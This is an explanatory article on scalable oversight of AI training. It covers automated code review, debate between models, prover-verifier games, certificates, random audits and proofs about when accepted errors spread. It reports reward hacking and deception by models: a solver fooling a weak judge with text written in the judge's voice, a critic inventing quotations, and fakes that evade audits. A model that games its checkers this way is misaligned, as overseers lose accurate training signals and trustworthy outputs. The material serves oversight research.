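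In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe an automatic code reviewer that OpenAI's engineers gave programmers. They weigh the work a correct comment saves against the time it takes to check and the damage from a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another fifteen. A comment with an 80% chance of being right then saves 35 minutes on average, and one with a 20% chance loses ten. The engineers let the reviewer miss some bugs so that programmers would trust its comments. For training, though, they prefer a checker that flags too much.

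The researchers' reviewer model found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed, even when it used a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code. This supports the claim that finding a fault takes less work than writing a correct program. But as the researchers cut the reviewer's token budget, its catch rate fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The reviewer and the writer are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. The researchers watch for signs that the model is learning to get past its own reviews, but say that no clean direct measurement of this exists.

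*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports the widest gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, yet the much stronger GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts on answers. A critic with little skill can still reach high agreement if most of the answers it sees deserve the same verdict, as did the checkers that approved nearly every step of the competition proofs. The answers also came from models trying to solve the questions, not to fool a critic.

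### Two models arguing before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate in which two models take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each model is rewarded for winning at the other's expense, so it has a reason to expose the other's errors.

In a debate between two models, each reply can narrow the dispute. For example, one model might argue that the town can safely close a hospital, and the other might reply that the plan relies on a false ambulance time. If they still disagree, they can turn to the table of journeys behind that figure, and then to a single entry that the judge can look up. OpenAI described the aim as reaching a claim simple enough to judge directly. Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate grew out of attempts to break complex questions into easier ones.

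Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with complexity theory. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle the questions in NP. If two perfect players debate, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size. PSPACE also contains co-NP, so in principle debate covers claims such as "this program has no security flaw", which may have no short proof that the judge could check. But real models may fail to find the flaw that a perfect opponent would point out.

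The evidence from judges is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could also be due to chance.

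Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), several experiments found that judges do worse under consultancy when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant hid the relevant evidence. Forcing the consultant to defend wrong answers makes debate look better by comparison.

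Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this advantage. A solver argues for its own answer, a critic is free to agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. They tested five pairings of strong and weak models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, using a score that weights equally how well the judge recognises correct and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two.

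In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. That can be enough to reverse what training favours. If fakes pass 60% of the time and honest attempts 55%, a critic that cuts the pass rate for fakes to 50% makes honest attempts earn more reward on average.

The critic helped only when it judged answers better than the judge did alone and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after hearing from the critic, treating its opinion as evidence. Both conditions failed in the same pairings, so the experiment can't separate their effects. One critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

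### Training a solver against a judge and a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on competition-style mathematics. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judges the outputs. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate runs, the solver model also acted as a critic. It wrote a short critique before the vote, and its reward as critic was the share of votes against the solver. The researchers used an answer key to measure accuracy but not to set these rewards.

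Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included remarks written in the voice of the judge or the critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

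| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% | accuracy falls |
| Weak judge after a critique | 74.7% | accuracy stays near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | accuracy levels off |

The gain at the peak is small, and the row for the answer key comes from one run. Staying near the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop. Some of the stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver's first answer. But accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, so slower training probably doesn't explain all of the stability.

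This work also supports the pessimists' reply, because the critic learned to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, since the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably ends this way by default. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic easily swayed it by inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

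A dishonest critic doesn't necessarily ruin the solver's training. Suppose that objections, true or false, lead the judge to reject 30% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones. A correct solution then gets an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.4, so training still favours correctness. This may be why the solver's accuracy improved about as much when the researchers told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. Training fails once false objections lead the judge to reject correct solutions as often as wrong ones.

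In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, and the critic improved only slowly. The same model learned to classify solutions well when they scored its own verdicts against the answer key. A critic that can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones can therefore still struggle to lead a weaker judge to the right verdict.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training with less compute by drawing many solutions from a model and keeping those a weak judge rated highest. On programming problems, choosing from more solutions raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critique before the verdict removed this effect, and selecting the most damaging critiques as well brought no measurable gain. On formal proofs in Lean, a further round of rebuttal lowered accuracy. The main experiments covered only 28 questions.

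A program can check the answers to all of these tasks, so the researchers could measure accuracy. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in advice and essays. Elasky and colleagues also cite a study of four kinds of oversight, including debate, in which success rates fell as the supervised system grew stronger relative to its supervisor.

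### Training the verifier too

In a prover-verifier game, the model that checks the answers is also trained, unlike the judge in those debates, which never learned from being fooled. Kirchner and colleagues, whose 2024 work Elasky and colleagues summarise, used such games to train a solver to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. Training a solver to write for a weak verifier can make it less accurate, which researchers call the legibility tax.

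*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by giving the explaining to a separate model, the translator.

1. The solver answers the question.
2. The translator takes one of two roles, each with probability one half. In the faithful role it writes a convincing proof of the solver's answer. In the sneaky role it writes a convincing proof of a wrong answer, and the developers show it the correct answer so that it knows what to avoid.
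3. The verifier learns to separate proofs of correct answers from proofs of wrong ones.

The sneaky role searches for the wrong answers that this verifier is most likely to accept, which measuring an average error rate does not do. The paper proves that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator faithfully presents the solver's answer, the verifier accepts the translator's proofs of correct answers, and the verifier rejects every sneaky proof. Training might never reach this equilibrium. The verifier also needs to learn from questions with known answers, so developers could train it on mathematics but would have to hope that its skill carried over to the hospital essay.

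### Certificates and smaller parts

Developers can also reject any answer that the solver submits without evidence. Suppose every claim in the hospital essay has to cite a page in a public document, and checking each claim against its page takes 15 minutes instead of 90. All 40 claims then take 10 hours instead of 60. A writer who invents an ambulance time now has to invent a source too, which a single lookup would expose. Writers can still cite a real table that measures something slightly different, or leave out awkward facts. The requirement also hurts honest writers if some true claims have no public source.

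A critic can also support an objection with evidence. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, useful critics named an input on which a program failed or a counterexample to the solver's proposed rule.

Splitting a long answer into parts can also help the checker. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes iterated amplification, which builds the training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. But small error rates add up when an answer has many parts. Suppose a checker catches 90% of false parts, wrongly rejects 2% of true ones, and passes an answer only if all 40 parts pass. An answer with one false part then passes 4.5% of the time, and a flawless one passes 45% of the time. Faking is much harder, but honest writers lose more than half of their reward.

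An answer can also be wrong as a whole when each part looks sound. Debate researchers call one version of this the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a long argument contains a mistake but neither the judge nor an honest opponent can find the faulty step. Theorists have proposed debate rules to reduce this risk. Elasky and colleagues also cite a design in which the honest player needs only moderate computation and a dishonest player gains nothing from using vastly more.

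Few experiments have tested splitting solutions into steps. Kenton and colleagues had their solver write its solutions in short numbered steps, without a critic. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. They suspect that the format left the solver less capacity for the mathematics. The experiment changed only how the answers were laid out, so it doesn't show what would happen if a checker rewarded each step separately.

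In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models resolve their disagreements step by step instead of arguing to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The researchers suggest that a weak judge can follow an agreed chain of steps more easily than competing sophisticated arguments. If both models make the same mistake, though, they have no disagreement to resolve, and the judge hears no objection.

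### What the verdicts alone cannot reveal

Critics, certificates and breaking work into smaller parts help when they provide information about correctness that the original verdict lacks. Moya and colleagues prove that some such information is necessary, starting from the conditions under which accepted errors spread.

Let q be the share of accepted errors among accepted answers. Let g be the average direction in which the model's parameters must move to make correct answers more likely, and let h and n be the same for accepted errors and rejected answers. If the checker passes every correct answer, training increases q exactly when

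(h − g) · (g − n) + q |h − g|² > 0

The second term is never negative and grows with q, so it adds more to the growth of q when accepted errors are already common. The first term depends on what correct answers and accepted errors have in common, and it is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct ones. If the first term is negative enough to outweigh the second, q falls.

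In the simplest case, the model has one answer of each kind and a separate parameter for each. Then q grows if accepted errors are more common than correct answers, which is the same as a faking ratio below one, measured in attempts. When the answers share parameters, the ratio is less reliable. The researchers simulated three starting points.

| Accepted errors among accepted answers at the start | Faking ratio in attempts | Correct answers during training |
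|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | rise |
| 30% | 2.3 | rise, then fall |
| 50% | 1 | fall throughout |

In the middle row, the model started with more than twice as many correct answers as accepted errors, but training still reduced its correctness in the end.

A rise in q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, doesn't always mean that fewer correct answers are accepted, because the checker may be accepting more answers overall. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60%. If q rises from 30% to 35%, accepted correct answers increase from 35% to 39% of all answers. If q rises to 45% instead, they fall to 33%.

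Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that a developer will notice this from the training record (all the questions, answers, verdicts, parameters and updates).

1. Imagine two training runs with the same model, questions and checker. In one, every accepted answer is correct. In the other, some accepted answers are wrong.
2. Both runs start from the same parameters and use the same random choices, so the model gives the same first answer in both.
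3. The checker gives the same verdict in both runs, so training makes the same update, and the next answer is the same too. Repeating this argument shows that the two records are identical throughout.
4. A monitor that reads only the record must therefore reach the same conclusion about both runs. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false in the first run. If it stays silent, it misses the errors in the second.

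Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. The record may fit equally well if the correct answers and the errors are swapped, so no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct answers. This limit applies to the common penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which uses no information about correctness.

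The proof rules out a guarantee, but some monitors may still be useful. For example, someone who knows that payroll tax depends on income can reject a function that returns the same tax for everybody, even though the three tests don't check for this. More judgements from the same weak judge may not help. When Kenton and colleagues asked their judge to choose the better of two solutions instead of judging one at a time, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster.

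### Random audits

A developer can audit a few answers to catch fakes that the ordinary check misses. Suppose an accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and honest attempts succeed half the time, so honest work earns 0.5 on average. A fake always passes the ordinary check, but the developer audits a random share a of accepted answers, and an audit always exposes a fake. If an exposed fake gets −1 instead, faking earns (1 − a) − a = 1 − 2a on average, which is less than 0.5 when a is above a quarter. If exposure only cancels the reward, faking earns 1 − a, and the developer has to audit more than half of accepted answers to make honest work earn more.

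More generally, let p be the success rate of honest attempts, d the share of audited fakes that the auditor recognises, and L the points below zero that an exposed fake receives. If auditors never condemn a correct answer, honesty pays better when

a > (1 − p) / (d (1 + L))

| Honest attempts that succeed | Reward for an exposed fake | Fakes the auditor recognises | Accepted answers to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
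| 50% | 0 | all | more than 50% |
| 50% | −1 | all | more than 25% |
| 50% | −1 | half | more than 50% |
| 50% | −9 | all | more than 5% |
| 10% | −1 | all | more than 45% |
| 10% | 0 | half | no audit rate is enough |

A heavier penalty reduces the number of audits needed, but it also punishes honest mistakes that the checker misses. It could teach a model to stop attempting hard questions, as heavy penalties for wrong answers did on the grade-school maths problems. Versions of GRPO that divide rewards by their spread would also weaken a rare, heavy penalty, as they did when used to train models to forecast.

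Moya and colleagues use audits to correct each training step. They work out which direction v makes the audited errors more likely and push the parameters the opposite way with strength λ. On its own, this push amounts to taking λ points from each audited error. It can make correct answers rarer as well, because both kinds of answer depend on the same parameters. The researchers therefore remove the part of v that lies along g_R, the direction of ordinary training:

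change in parameters = g_R − λ (v − the part of v along g_R)

The remaining push leaves the acceptance rate growing as fast as before, at least for that moment. Since every accepted answer is either correct or an error, any slowdown in the growth of accepted errors is matched by an equal speedup in the growth of accepted correct answers.

They prove a limit on q over time t:

q(t) ≤ q(0) e^(−λκt) + (D / 4λκ) (1 − e^(−λκt))

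Here κ measures how effectively the push acts against errors, and D is the reward's strongest pressure towards errors. If λκ is 2 and D is 0.4, the limit falls towards 5%, whatever the initial share. The proof requires audits to cover every accepted error the model produces and the push to stay effective throughout training.

The researchers tested the correction on the digit task from the first section, where ordinary GRPO left the model with 2.2% correct answers. The model got 97.2% correct when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were. Partial auditing had a large effect, but the task suited it. Nearly all the fake answers copied the hint in the prompt, so a few audits were enough to show what the rest looked like. Each audit would reveal less if the test suite had a different gap for each program. The audits were also free of errors, because a program could compute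 the correct digits.

Audits of harder tasks take a lot of time. In a training run as long as Bottman and Oblomkov's, if the checker accepted half of the answers, auditing a quarter of those would mean 6,400 audits. These would take software maintainers about 1,070 hours at ten minutes per patch, and would take readers of the hospital essay 384,000 hours.

Auditors can be fooled too. As auditors, the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues would have a d, the chance of catching a fake, of about 0.7, because they approved about 30% of the wrong programs even before RLHF. With a penalty of −1 and honest attempts that succeed half the time, the developer would have to audit 36% of accepted answers instead of 25%. But d is an average over many fakes, and audits remove the advantage only of those that auditors can recognise. A fake that they never recognise has a d of zero and gets the full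 reward however many answers they audit.
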